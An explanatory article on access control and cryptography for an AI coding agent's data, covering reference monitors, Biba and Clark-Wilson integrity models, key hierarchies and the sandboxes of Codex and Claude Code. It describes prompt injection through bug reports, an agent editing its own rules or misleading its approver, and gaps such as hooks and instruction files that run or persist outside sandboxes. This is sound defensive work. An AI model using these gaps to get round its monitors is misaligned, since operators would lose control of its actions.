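# Cryptographic access control and signed partitions for AI system data: permission models and their limits

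## What do encryption, signatures and access rules each protect in an AI system?

Access control is the part of computer security that sets rules for who may read or change stored data. An operating system enforces these rules each time a program opens a file. Cryptography can enforce some of them even where the operating system can't. If a thief steals a disk, the operating system's rules no longer apply, but the thief still cannot read an encrypted file on it.

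For these purposes, an AI system is a collection of stored data: a program, a very large file of numbers the program uses to compute the model's output, and smaller files of instructions, notes and records. The AI reads some of these files and writes to others while it works. Engineers can divide the data into partitions, each with its own read and write rules, and choose a mechanism to enforce the rules on each one.

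*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what cryptography and AI can do for each other, uses the standard division of security into confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (nobody has tampered with it) and availability (the system keeps running). Encryption protects confidentiality, and signatures protect integrity. Neither does much to protect availability, since an attacker who can delete a file can still delete it if it is encrypted or signed.

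### An agent with seven partitions

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its software. The agent is a language model inside a program that carries out the actions the model requests. It reads bug reports, edits source code, runs the tests and, within limits, releases new versions. The operator is the person or organisation entitled to change the agent's program and limits. The agent's data is divided into seven partitions.

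| Partition | What it holds | What an unwanted change would do |
|---|---|---|
| Core module | The program that runs the model and passes on or refuses the actions it requests | Remove the refusals, so that the agent's limits stop working |
| Weights | The numbers, set in training, from which the program computes the model's output | Alter the agent's behaviour in ways that are very hard to read off the file |
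| Rules | The operator's limits: which code the agent may edit, and which actions need a person's approval | Widen the agent's permissions while every program runs as designed |
| Memory | Notes that the agent keeps from one job to the next | Carry a false fact or a planted instruction into later jobs |
| Workspace | Copies of source code, drafts and test results | Spoil the current job, or put a flaw into the next release if nobody reviews it |
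| Log | The record of what the agent read, requested and did | Hide an earlier action from whoever investigates it |
| Key store | The passwords and cryptographic keys that the work requires | Lock the agent out, or substitute a key that an attacker knows |

For the key store, unwanted reading is usually worse than unwanted change, because anyone who copies a password can use it. The workspace has to change constantly, while the rules should change only when the operator decides. Memory is harder to protect because the agent has to write to it, and its contents then shape what the agent does next. Permission models define who gets which rights over each partition. This section covers the tools that could enforce those rights.

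### What each cryptographic tool lets its holder do

**Symmetric encryption** uses one secret key both to scramble data and to restore it, so only someone with the key can read the file. It is usually built on a block cipher such as AES, which scrambles 128 bits (16 characters of plain text) at a time. A "mode of operation" extends the cipher to longer files. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats secrecy and protection against tampering as separate services that a mode can provide. Its *Block Cipher Modes* page defines a mode as a way to provide "an information service, such as confidentiality or authentication". *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation Methods and Techniques* (Dworkin, 2001) specifies five modes, all for confidentiality.

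A **hash function** uses no key and turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash or digest. No practical method is known for finding other data with the same digest, so someone who holds a trustworthy 32-byte digest can check a weights file of many gigabytes against it. The digest has to be somewhere the attacker cannot write. If it is stored next to the file, an attacker who changes the file can also replace the digest with one that matches.

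A **message authentication code (MAC)** closes that gap with a secret key. The key's holder computes a short tag from the data and the key, and an attacker without the key cannot make a matching tag for altered data. NIST's *Current Modes* page lists two constructions: CMAC, which uses a block cipher, and HMAC, which uses a hash function. A MAC's weakness in an AI system is that anyone who can check a tag can also make one. If the core module holds the key to check the rules file, an attacker who takes over the module can rewrite the rules and tag them correctly.

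**A digital signature** uses one key to sign and another to verify. The operator signs the rules file with a private key and stores the signature beside the file. The core module later uses the operator's public key to check that the signature matches the file. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024) specifies one such scheme, ML-DSA, in which anyone with the public key can check a signature but only the holder of the private key can produce one. The agent's machine therefore never needs the private key, which can stay in a safe in another building. The public key doesn't have to be secret, but it must be protected from replacement, because an attacker who swaps in his own public key can sign files that the core module will accept.

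NIST describes the signature scheme ML-DSA as "believed" to resist forgery, even by an attacker with a large quantum computer. That belief rests on the difficulty of a mathematical problem called Module Learning With Errors. The standard also cautions that security depends on keeping the private key secret, and that a conforming product does not by itself make the surrounding system secure. A valid signature shows that somebody applied the key to exactly this data, so a rules file with a mistake in it will still pass verification if the operator signed it that way.

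### One altered byte

Encryption limits who can read data. A signature reveals changes to the data but does not prevent them. Preventing changes requires either a component that controls every write or a medium that nobody can write to.

The agent's rules file contains the line `release_without_approval = 0`. An attacker has found a badly configured backup server that lets him write to the file's disk, and he wants to change the 0 to a 1. He has to flip one bit, because the usual text encoding stores "0" as 00110000 and "1" as 00110001.

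Suppose the company only encrypted the file, using counter mode (CTR), one of Dworkin's five modes. CTR uses the key to generate a stream of bits and combines each bit *p* of the file with one bit *k* of the stream by exclusive-or (⊕), which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. The encrypted bit is *c* = *p* ⊕ *k*. The attacker flips it to *c* ⊕ 1. On decryption, the core module computes *c* ⊕ 1 ⊕ *k*, which equals *p* ⊕ 1, the opposite of the original bit. The line now reads `release_without_approval = 1`. The attacker can do this without learning the key or reading the file. He only needs to know the digit's position in the file, which he could get from a published template.

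Some other modes would make this attack less precise. In a talk on block cipher modes, Mouha (2023) described how flipping one bit of ciphertext affects the decrypted text when there is no MAC. In CTR and output feedback mode, it flips only the corresponding bit. In cipher block chaining (CBC), it garbles one block and flips one bit in the next. In ECB and XTS, which is commonly used for disks, it garbles the corresponding block. An attacker changing a chosen bit in CBC would therefore garble the 16 characters before the target block, which may not matter if they belong to a comment. None of these modes reports an error on decryption. Some newer modes, such as GCM, combine encryption with a MAC and would detect the change, so a reader can't tell from the word "encrypted" in a product description whether the product detects tampering.

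If the file is only signed, it is stored in plain text with the operator's signature beside it. The attacker can read it and change the byte to 1 but cannot produce a new valid signature, so verification will fail. The changed byte is still on the disk, though. If the core module reads the file without verifying it, or only logs a warning when verification fails, the agent starts releasing software without approval, and an auditor may not discover this until a month later.

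If the file is signed and the core module acts as the monitor, the module verifies the signature before acting on any of the file and does not start the agent if verification fails. The altered byte therefore has no effect on the agent's permissions. The attacker can still stop the agent at any time by damaging the file. For most companies that is a much better failure than an unapproved release, but a hospital or power grid operator might weigh the two differently.

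Even in the last set-up, the byte on the disk changed, and the refusal came only at loading. To stop the write, the company could put the rules on a medium that no program can write to, such as a read-only memory chip or a disk with a physical write-protect switch. This works however clever the program is, but the operator has to go to the machine even to correct a typing error. A more flexible choice is a monitor that examines each attempted write and refuses the forbidden ones. It protects only the routes that pass through it, and the backup server in the example was a route around it. A careful design therefore checks both at writing, to block forbidden changes, and at loading, to catch changes that bypassed the monitor.

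### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

The idea of such a monitor goes back at least to the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and to write and run their own programs on it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the conclusions of a panel convened on the problem. They centered on the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user or program may do. The permissions form a grid, with programs and users down the side, the things they might use across the top, and entries such as READ or WRITE in the cells. In the company's grid, the cell where the agent's row meets the rules column might hold only READ.

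Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

1. It must be tamper-proof. If a user can alter the monitor, its verdicts are worth nothing.
2. It must always be invoked. If some group of programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
3. It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases, or that it really does run every time.

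The report applied this standard to a commercial system of the day, GCOS III on a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was a kind of reference monitoring. But the operating system mostly ran with that check suspended, even when working on a user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself did not meet the standard as a monitor either, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. On resistance to tampering, Anderson cited several successful break-ins.

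The same test can be applied to the software agent. If the core module checks every file the agent asks to edit, but the agent can also reach those files directly through a command line, the second requirement fails. If there is no checking program and the only barrier is an instruction telling the model to leave the rules file alone, the model may nearly always obey, but it is still not a reference monitor, because nobody can analyse billions of weights completely enough to show that it obeys in every case. Allen and colleagues reach a similar view on practical grounds. They expect defences inside the model to prove inadequate as agents gain autonomy and access to infrastructure, and they call for protection at the level of the surrounding system. This is a forecast by researchers whose own field supplies many of the proposed tools, but the third requirement is an independent reason to take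 it seriously.

Testing by attack does not fill the gap. Anderson observed of "tiger teams", groups hired to break into a system, that fixing the flaws they find gives no assurance that they found all of them. When a team fails to break in, the security of the system is simply unknown. (None of the efforts known to the panel had failed.)

A monitor also depends on things outside itself. Anderson listed reliable identification of users, physical protection of the machine, protected communications and correctly working hardware. Everything the protection depends on is called the trusted computing base. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* glossary entry defines it as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware, firmware (the low-level software built into devices) and software, that together enforce a security policy. It makes sense to count people too.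 Anderson's panel worried that someone building or maintaining a system would plant a "trap door", a hidden way past the controls, and wanted staff with security clearances to write the security functions in a secure environment.

For the software agent, the trusted computing base includes the processor, the operating system, the core module, the code that verifies signatures, the stored public key, the tools that built all of these, and the employee who holds the private key. A flaw in any one of them can undo the protection. The designer aims to keep the weights, memory and workspace off this list, so that the limits on writing hold whatever the model outputs.

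### Three threats

An outsider may alter the stored data, as the attacker on the backup server did. Signatures work best against this threat, provided that the system checks them and rejects files that fail. Encryption keeps the same outsider from reading the data.

An outsider can also steer the agent through text it reads, without tampering with any files. Suppose a bug report says the quickest fix is to copy the company's passwords into a public test file. The agent has the right to read the report, use the passwords and write test files. If it follows the advice, no signature check fails and no partition is changed improperly. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, because someone without its legitimate rights induces it to use them on his behalf. Signing the incoming text would help only a little. Allen and colleagues point out that when a system fetches data from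 the web, a check can establish that a weather report came from a particular site, but not that it is raining. Similarly, a signature on a bug report would identify the customer who sent it without showing that the advice in it is safe. The defence has to come from narrower rights, for instance a core module that never lets one job both read passwords and write to public files.

Finally, the AI itself may seek a change, for example to the rule that requires approval. The closest precedent is the malicious user, the problem that occupied the Air Force panel. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) distinguishes this user, who already has access, from the external attacker, who must first gain it. The panel found that defences against external attackers were "by and large adequate", but that most systems had no adequate defence against malicious users. A user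 who can write programs can use the computer itself to break its controls. Restricting users to fixed commands reduces the danger but does not remove it, because they can still probe for flaws with nonsensical parameters and unexpected interruptions.

An agent that maintains software writes and runs programs all day, so it starts in the strongest position a malicious user could have. Signing the rules protects them from the agent only if it cannot use the signing key, and a check works against the agent only if it cannot edit the checker. These conditions limit what the agent can write or use, but not what it tries to achieve. An agent that cannot change the approval rule can still write a misleading summary for the person who gives the approval.

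## Which parts of its own data should an AI system be able to read and write?

The grid of permissions that Anderson's panel described is called an access matrix. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) defined it precisely in *Protection in Operating Systems*. Its rows are a set *S* of subjects (users and running programs), and its columns are a set *O* of objects. Every subject is also an object, because one program may hold rights over another. The cell *P*[*s*, *o*] contains the rights that subject *s* has to object *o*. Rights are only names, so a designer can add others if "read" and "write" are too coarse.

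Four subjects are enough for the software agent: the operator and the core module, both introduced above, an auditor, and the model's process. The auditor checks afterwards what the agent did, and should not belong to the operator's team. Because the weights cannot open a file themselves, "the model's process" refers to the commands, scripts and test runs that the core module starts at the model's request.

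### The completed matrix

| Subject | Core module | Weights | Rules | Memory | Workspace | Log | Key store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's process | none | none | read | read | read, write | none | none |
| Core module | read | read | read | read, write | read, write | append | read |
| Operator | read, write | read, write | read, write | read, write | read, write | read | write |
| Auditor | read | read | read | read | read | read | none |

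Nothing that runs during a job can write to the core module or the weights. The core module reads both to load them, and the operator updates them. The model's process has no access to either because it doesn't need them for its work. Access would also add risk, since reading the module's code would make flaws easier to find, and a command that can read the weights may be able to send them to someone else. The auditor reads both files to compare their digests with the ones on record.

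The model's process can read the permission rules, so the model can plan within its limits instead of attempting actions that will be refused. Read access also exposes gaps in the rules, so a cautious operator might remove it and accept some wasted work. The core module reads the rules to apply them, the auditor reads them to see which ones applied at the time, and only the operator can change them.

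The model's process can read memory but cannot write to it directly. When the model produces a note worth keeping, the core module stores it with a record of its origin. The operator can delete planted notes, and the auditor can look for them. The model's process can write freely only in the workspace. The core module fills the workspace with fresh source code at the start of a job and collects the result. The operator's developers can repair or discard drafts there, and the auditor has read-only access.

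The log needs a right of its own. "Append" lets a subject add entries at the end without altering or removing earlier ones. The core module has this right because every request passes through it. If the model's process had it too, a script could bury a real entry under thousands of false ones. The operator can read the log but not edit it, since the operator may also have something to hide. (An operator who replaces the core module can still stop future entries.)

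The core module reads a password from the key store and adds it to an outgoing request, so the model's process never receives it. The operator can install or replace a key but has no reason to read one back. The auditor holds no keys but can learn from the log when the core module used each one.

A system can store the access matrix by rows or by columns. A row is a list of one subject's rights, called capabilities. A column is an access list, which is attached to an object and specifies who may do what to it.

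### Rules for secrecy and rules for integrity

An operator can decide 28 cells one by one, but this is impractical with thousands of files, so researchers in the 1970s looked for general rules that would decide each cell from labels. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) began the work that led to the best-known rules for secrecy. Each subject and object gets a secrecy level, such as public or secret. A subject may not read an object above its own level ("no read up") or write to an object below it ("no write down"). The ban on writing down, which came a little later, stops a program that is allowed to read secrets but contains hidden malicious code from copying them into a public file.

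These rules suit the key store and the weights, where theft is a serious danger. If the operator labels both secret and the model's process public, the process cannot read them. The core module reads secret keys and also writes to the public workspace, so it needs an exemption from the ban on writing to less secret levels. That exemption is another reason to keep the module small and check it closely.

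The Bell–LaPadula rules for secrecy let a low-level subject write *up*, into a file it cannot read. A public process could therefore overwrite the whole key store. Labels can also change. McLean (1987) constructed System Z, which responds to any request by lowering every label to the bottom level and then granting access, all without breaking the Bell–LaPadula rules. Some defenders replied that the model tacitly assumes fixed labels, a principle called tranquility. McLean answered that tranquility does not appear in the published model, that one of the model's own example rules violates it, and that a model without any relabelling would be too restrictive to use. For an AI system, the labels belong in the rules partition, because a process that can edit labels can undo the protection without breaking the rules.

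Kenneth Biba's integrity model, from 1977, turns both rules around. If *i*(*x*) is the integrity level of *x*, a high level means that people rely on it heavily. Under the strict version of the model:

- subject *s* may read object *o* only if *i*(*s*) ≤ *i*(*o*) ("no read down");
- subject *s* may write object *o* only if *i*(*o*) ≤ *i*(*s*) ("no write up").

Therefore, information never flows upward, however many steps it takes. Suppose subject *s*₁ reads *o*₁ and writes *o*₂, then *s*₂ reads *o*₂ and writes *o*₃, and so on. At step *k*, *i*(*s*ₖ) ≤ *i*(*o*ₖ) by the read rule and *i*(*o*ₖ₊₁) ≤ *i*(*s*ₖ) by the write rule, so *i*(*o*ₖ₊₁) ≤ *i*(*o*ₖ). This means no file has a higher level than the one before it. A sentence from a web page can't reach the rules file through any series of intermediate files, as long as the labels are right and every access goes through the monitor.

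Biba's rules suit the core module and the rules file, which need protection from change more than from reading. The weights need both kinds of protection, which a single label can't provide. If one level is used for both, a reader must be at or above the object's level for secrecy and at or below it for integrity, so only subjects at exactly that level can read the object. Ray (2018), in a course on computer security, draws the same conclusion and recommends independent labels for secrecy and integrity.

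### An agent that reads a web page

Suppose, contrary to the matrix above, that the company lets an agent update the rules file. The core module, the weights and the rules have integrity level 2, the reviewed source code has level 1, and web pages and customers' bug reports have level 0. The operator starts the agent at level 2. While editing the rules, the agent finds an unfamiliar setting and requests a web page that explains the setting.

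Under strict Biba, the monitor refuses the request because reading would require 2 ≤ 0. Starting the agent at a lower level would not solve the problem. At level 1, it could write source code but not read reports of the bugs it is supposed to fix. At level 0, it could read everything but could not change the source code or the rules.

Biba also proposed a low-water-mark policy, which permits the read and then lowers the reader's level. After a subject reads an object, its level becomes min(*i*(*s*), *i*(*o*)), which here is min(2, 0) = 0. The agent gets its explanation, but it can no longer write to the rules file, whose level is 2, or to the source code. Its level can only fall, so the only way to recover those rights is to start a fresh agent that hasn't read the page. An agent that finishes its edit before reading the page is unaffected, but one that looks up an error message forty minutes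 into a job may be unable to save the result.

A third version, the ring policy, fixes the subject's level and lets it read anything but not write above that level. This is much more convenient, but it assumes that subjects process their inputs correctly, according to lecture slides from Purdue University. The other versions assume that what a subject reads may contaminate it. A language model that can follow an instruction hidden in a bug report can be contaminated in this way, so the ring policy is a poor fit for an agent with valuable write access.

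Strict integrity is most limiting for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, because one screen mixes an application's own buttons with text that strangers wrote. According to *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), treating the whole screen as untrusted would keep integrity but make the agent useless. The paper proposes masking user-generated content before the screen image reaches the privileged model. Any region of the image without a matching entry in the screen's structured description stays masked by default. This recovers much of the agent's usefulness, but the integrity guarantee then depends on the masking, because a single missed item exposes the privileged model to an attacker's text.

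Another remedy, the "dual-LLM" pattern, divides the work between two models. A privileged model can use tools but never sees untrusted data, and a quarantined model reads that data but has no tools. This is enough for jobs whose steps don't depend on what the data contains, such as fetching a file and forwarding it. It doesn't help an agent that has to read a bug report to decide which code to change. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) loosens the pattern with a low-water-mark rule. A helper agent may use tools even after reading untrusted text, but its privilege drops to that of the text's source. The main agent, which hasn't read the text, keeps its own privilege and can still send a message at the end.

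The same rule can apply to stored data. In *ClawMMU* (2026), a system for managing agents' memory, a note derived from several sources takes the lowest authority among them, and only the owner can raise it. If nobody could, the contents of memory would gradually fall to the lowest level, since one untrusted source is enough to lower everything derived from it.

The completed matrix puts the model's process and the workspace at level 0. The process can read bug reports, web pages and reviewed code, but strict Biba stops it from writing to any higher level. All its output is therefore untrusted, including good bug fixes. Something has to raise a fix to level 1 before the company can release it.

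### Approved procedures and tokens

The Clark–Wilson model deals with this step. It came out of commercial practice, where bank clerks change balances without editing the accounts file directly. Data may change only through approved procedures, which the model calls well-formed transactions, and no one person may carry out every part of a sensitive change, which it calls separation of duty. For the software agent, a release procedure could copy the draft, run the tests on a clean machine, show a developer the differences and build the product only if the developer approves, since the agent can't approve its own draft.

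The log and the memory also suit the Clark–Wilson model, because both must change during ordinary work but only in certain ways. "Append an entry" is a small approved procedure. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) adapts separation of duty to an agent's notes, so that a note gains authority only if at least two independent parties support it. The weakness of Clark–Wilson is that somebody has to write and check the procedures. For example, a release procedure that runs the tests in the agent's own workspace would let the agent replace them.

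Capabilities control access at a finer scale. A capability is an unforgeable token that names an object and a right to it. If the core module gives a job a capability for only one copy of the source code, the job cannot reach another project's code, even if the same agent worked on it earlier. This suits the workspace, where the files needed change from job to job. It also reduces the risk of a confused deputy, because the program uses only the rights that came with the task.

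Help Net Security's July 2026 article *Nono* describes an open-source sandbox that applies a similar idea to passwords. Each tool the agent calls can reach only the files and network addresses that the call requires, and it receives a stand-in for the real password. A trusted program outside the sandbox swaps in the real password on requests to approved services, and the tool's access expires when the call ends. A hijacked tool can still misuse an approved service during the call, but it can't steal the password.

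### Can a right ever leak?

So far the matrix has stood still. In most computer systems, though, programs and users change it constantly, for instance when the owner of a file shares it with a colleague. Harrison and colleagues modelled such changes as commands. A command checks whether certain rights are in certain cells and, if they are, adds or deletes rights or creates or destroys subjects and objects. One of their examples lets an owner share a file:

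> if *own* is in (owner, file), then enter *r* into (friend, file)

where *r* may be read, write or execute. They said that a right "leaks" when some command enters it in a cell that did not contain it before. This isn't always bad, since sharing is often the purpose. To ask a useful question, one first deletes the trusted subjects from the matrix, and then asks whether any sequence of commands by the others could put the right somewhere new. If no sequence could, the starting position is safe for that right.

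Harrison and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system of rules. Their proof uses an access matrix to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each subject stands for one cell of the machine's tape and "owns" the next. A subject's rights to itself encode the symbol in its cell, and an extra right marks the machine's current position and state. Each kind of step has its own command, and a command creates a new subject when the machine needs more tape. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine ever will. By simulating a universal machine, they also obtained a single set of rules for which the question is undecidable. The question remains undecidable even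 if commands can never remove rights, according to the slides for Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.

Restrictions can make the question decidable. If each command makes only one change to the matrix, an algorithm can check every sequence of commands up to a maximum length. In the original proof, that maximum is *g*(|*S*| + 1)(|*O*| + 1) + 1 commands for *g* kinds of right, |*S*| subjects and |*O*| objects. For the software agent, with three kinds of right, four subjects and eleven objects (the partitions and the subjects themselves), it is 181. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found that the proof wrongly treats such systems as if rights only accumulated, and corrected it. The restriction is too severe for most purposes, because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes. The question is also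 decidable if the rules instead forbid creating anything new, but the time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the matrix.

The take-grant model, which represents rights as arrows between subjects and objects, is more encouraging. A subject with a "take" arrow to another can copy the other's rights, and a subject with a "grant" arrow to another can give it its own rights. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, credits Jones, Lipton and Snyder with showing in 1976 that safety in their system is decidable in time proportional to the system's size. A system can therefore allow general sharing and still be checked quickly, if its rules have the right form.

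Even though the general question is undecidable, a given system may still be safe, and it may be possible to prove it. A designer who wants an answer must choose rules for which the question is decidable. The simplest choice is a matrix that the AI cannot edit. Without the operator, the subjects in the software agent's matrix have no command that could change a cell. The table shows that the model's process has no write access to the rules and can never gain it. New files don't change this if each inherits the permissions of its partition, and a new process can inherit the row of the process that started it.

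Now suppose the operator lets the agent create helper agents and pass them whatever rights they need. The agent can then create subjects and change their rights, the two operations that the undecidability proof relies on. The operator might still be able to prove the arrangement safe, but the proof would cover only those particular rules, and each revision would need a new one.

### Configuration files count as code

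The matrix records who may write to a file, but not what other programs later do with it. If the model's process can write a file that the core module later runs, the process gains the core module's powers without any change to the matrix. The file might be a few lines of settings in an ordinary project folder.

A process that can edit certain files can choose commands that will run later, and NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* gives many examples from coding agents. A settings file contains "hooks", which are commands that the agent's program runs on certain events, such as when the user submits a request. The settings for a local Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, which connects the agent to some outside tools, include the command that starts the server. "Skills" are packages of instructions that may contain scripts. Outside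 the agent, a command shell runs the file `.zshrc` each time it starts. Hooks and MCP start-up commands often run outside the sandbox that confined the process that edited them.

Instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `.cursorrules` are less obviously code because they contain ordinary sentences about how to work on a project. No processor executes them, but the core module adds them to the model's input in later sessions, where they affect the model's requests. A sentence telling the agent to send test results to a certain address can therefore have the same effect as a script that sends them. One successful injection in a bug report can put such a sentence in the file, where it remains for later sessions and, if the repository is shared, reaches every colleague who copies the project.

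NVIDIA's internal attack team treats three controls as mandatory:

- block network connections except to known destinations;
- block writes outside the workspace;
- block writes to configuration files wherever they are, including inside the workspace.

The restrictions differ in how far a user's approval can override them. A user may approve a new network connection or an ordinary write outside the workspace, but a company-wide list should block the most sensitive paths even if the user approves. Users should have to edit the agent's configuration files by hand, with no option to approve the agent's edits, because people who see dozens of approval requests a day get used to clicking yes. The guidance is based on the team's experience of attacks, not a controlled comparison, but the argument about hooks holds regardless of how often attacks occur.

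### What coding agents enforce in 2026

AIOS, a 2024 design for an operating system for language-model agents, included an access manager, but ran as a layer on top of the computer's own operating system. NVIDIA argues for enforcement in the operating system itself, because a program that checks the agent's requests cannot track what a command does once it is running. For example, a test that the agent wrote could open the rules file. The kernel, the central part of the operating system, handles every attempt to open a file, whichever program makes it.

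In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, Mehta and Agarwal (2026) reach the same view after a year of running an agent that maintains Microsoft cloud services. They assume the agent will eventually do the wrong thing and warn that a control within its reach is "just one tool call away from being bypassed".

Linux has a kernel feature called Landlock for this purpose, and macOS has Seatbelt. Both take rights away from a process. According to Help Net Security's description of Nono, which uses both, these limits last for the life of the process. Linux also has bubblewrap, which gives a process a restricted view of the file system, and seccomp, which limits the requests a process can make to the kernel.

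OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses these mechanisms to offer three sandbox modes, described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. "Read-only" lets the agent look at files, "workspace-write" also lets it edit files and run commands in the project folder, and "danger-full-access" removes the sandbox. A separate approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. Anthropic documents a comparable sandbox with different defaults for its coding agent, Claude Code.

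| | Codex (documentation of June 2026) | Claude Code (documentation of October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first use | On | Off until someone turns it on |
| Kernel mechanism | Seatbelt, or bubblewrap with seccomp | Seatbelt or bubblewrap |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | Project folder and temporary folders | Project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds |
| Network for sandboxed commands | Off | No sites allowed in advance; new ones need approval in the ordinary modes |
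| Read-only inside the project | `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` | Settings, skills and hooks in `.claude`; `.mcp.json`; shell start-up files; editor settings; hooks and configuration in `.git` |

The last row shows NVIDIA's rule about configuration files in practice. Anthropic gives the same reason for it: a command able to edit those files could grant itself permissions or add a hook that runs outside the sandbox. To exempt a single protected path, a user has to switch off protection for the whole file system. Codex and Claude Code differ in how they treat Git, the program that records versions of source code. Codex protects the entire `.git` folder, so saving a version has to happen outside the sandbox, while Claude Code protects only the parts that can run commands or redirect Git.

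Neither list of read-only paths includes a project's main instruction file (`CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code, `AGENTS.md` for Codex), although NVIDIA's reasoning covers such files. Leaving them writable is practical because developers often ask an agent to keep its own instructions up to date. However, it also means that one job can influence the next.

An operator can also write a matrix row directly. An example in OpenAI's *Permissions* sets the project folder to "write", a folder of editor settings to "read" and every file ending in `.env`, where developers often keep passwords, to "deny". A user could still choose a looser mode, so OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows a second file in which the company's administrators allow only "read-only" and "workspace-write". This second file restricts users roughly as the rules partition restricts the agent.

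Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside it, and Claude Code's permission rules govern them instead. Hooks and MCP servers also run outside the sandbox. If the sandbox cannot start, for instance because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. It may also rerun a command outside the sandbox if the command fails inside, after a check that depends on the user's settings. Anthropic provides settings to disable both behaviors, and a company that relies on the sandbox as a security boundary would need to use them.

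The entire Claude Code program can also run inside a sandbox, but according to Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*, it then needs write access to its own configuration folder. If that outer sandbox were the only one, the commands the model requests would have the same write access and could change the settings meant to restrict them. This is the practical reason the matrix has separate rows for the model's process and the core module.

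## Can encryption keys enforce those rules, and who should hold them?

Encryption can enforce the "read" entries of the access matrix even where no program checks them. The company encrypts each partition with a separate key and grants permission to read a partition by handing over its key.

Ehud Gudes described a file system of this kind in 1980. According to *On the Practicality of Cryptographically Enforcing Dynamic Access Control Policies* (Garrison, Shull and colleagues, 2016), he left several practical questions open, including how to distribute keys to users and what happens when the rules change. Gudes was protecting files on a single machine, so users had to trust its access control system to handle their keys and erase them from memory promptly. The software agent's core module needs the same trust, because it holds a key whenever it decrypts something.

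### Computing keys from other keys

With one key per partition and a fresh workspace key for every job, the operator would soon have thousands of keys to store. A key hierarchy replaces most of that storage with a calculation. Let *F*(key, label) be a keyed one-way function: anyone with the key can compute it quickly, but nobody can work back from the result to the key. HMAC, the hash-based MAC described earlier, can serve as *F*. The operator picks a random 256-bit root key and computes the others:

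- run key = *F*(root key, "run")
- rules key = *F*(root key, "rules")
- memory key = *F*(run key, "memory")
- workspace key for job 17 = *F*(run key, "workspace 17")

The operator gives the core module the run key and the rules key. The core module can then compute the memory key, and a new workspace key whenever a job starts, without contacting the operator.

Suppose the operator takes the cautious option and hides the rules from the model's process by giving it only the memory key. To get the rules key, the process would have to recover the run key from the memory key, then the root key from the run key, and then compute *F*(root key, "rules"). Each recovery means finding a 256-bit key from an HMAC output. No known method on an ordinary computer is much faster than trying all 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) keys.

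Holding one derived key must also not help anyone work out another. A function could be hard to invert and still produce a run key and a rules key that share most of their bits. Designers therefore rely on the stronger property that outputs for different labels look like unrelated random numbers to anyone without the parent key. Cryptographers' confidence that HMAC has this property depends on assumptions about its underlying hash function.

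A tree gives each key only one parent, which doesn't quite fit the matrix. The core module reads memory and the key store but not the log. The auditor reads memory and the log but not the key store. If each is to hold a single key, the memory key needs two parents. Selim Akl and Peter Taylor solved this problem in 1983. Let *n* be the product of two large secret primes and *K*₀ a secret number. Each key holder or partition *i* gets a public exponent *t*ᵢ and the key *K*ᵢ = *K*₀^*t*ᵢ mod *n*, where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Someone with *K*ᵢ can compute *K*ⱼ in one step:

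> *K*ⱼ = *K*ᵢ^(*t*ⱼ/*t*ᵢ) mod *n*

This works if *t*ⱼ/*t*ᵢ is a whole number, so the operator chooses exponents that divide evenly only where the matrix allows access. These would do for part of the software agent:

| | Core module | Auditor | Memory | Log | Key store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 21 | 22 | 462 | 330 | 210 |

The core module raises its key to the power 462/21 = 22 to get the memory key, and the auditor raises hers to the power 462/22 = 21. The core module can't do the same for the log, because 330/21 is not a whole number. It would have to extract a root modulo *n*, and no practical way to do that is known without the two secret primes. A large quantum computer could find those primes, but it would threaten HMAC much less. The exponents also protect against collusion. Someone who pools the keys of the core module, memory and key store still can't compute the log's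 key, because those three exponents are all divisible by 7 and the log's is not.

### Separate keys for reading and writing

Anyone who can decrypt with a symmetric key can also encrypt with it. If the model's process held the memory key and could write to the disk, it could replace a note with a forgery that decrypts correctly. A system needs a second key to separate permission to read from permission to write.

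SiRiUS, a 2003 design for storing files on untrusted servers, gives each file an encryption key and a signing key pair. Readers receive the encryption key and can check signatures with the public key. Writers also receive the private key.

Tahoe-LAFS, an open-source storage system, combines this split with a key hierarchy. For each file that can change, it generates a private signing key, hashes it to get a write key, and hashes the write key to get a read key. It then encrypts the signing key under the write key and stores the result with the file. A user with the write key can recover the signing key and compute the read key, but a user with only the read key can't derive either of the other two. The short strings that carry these keys are capabilities in the sense used above, and anyone who holds one can derive a weaker one for someone else.

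In the software agent, the model's process would get the read key for memory, and the core module would get the write key. Only the operator would have the write key for the rules.

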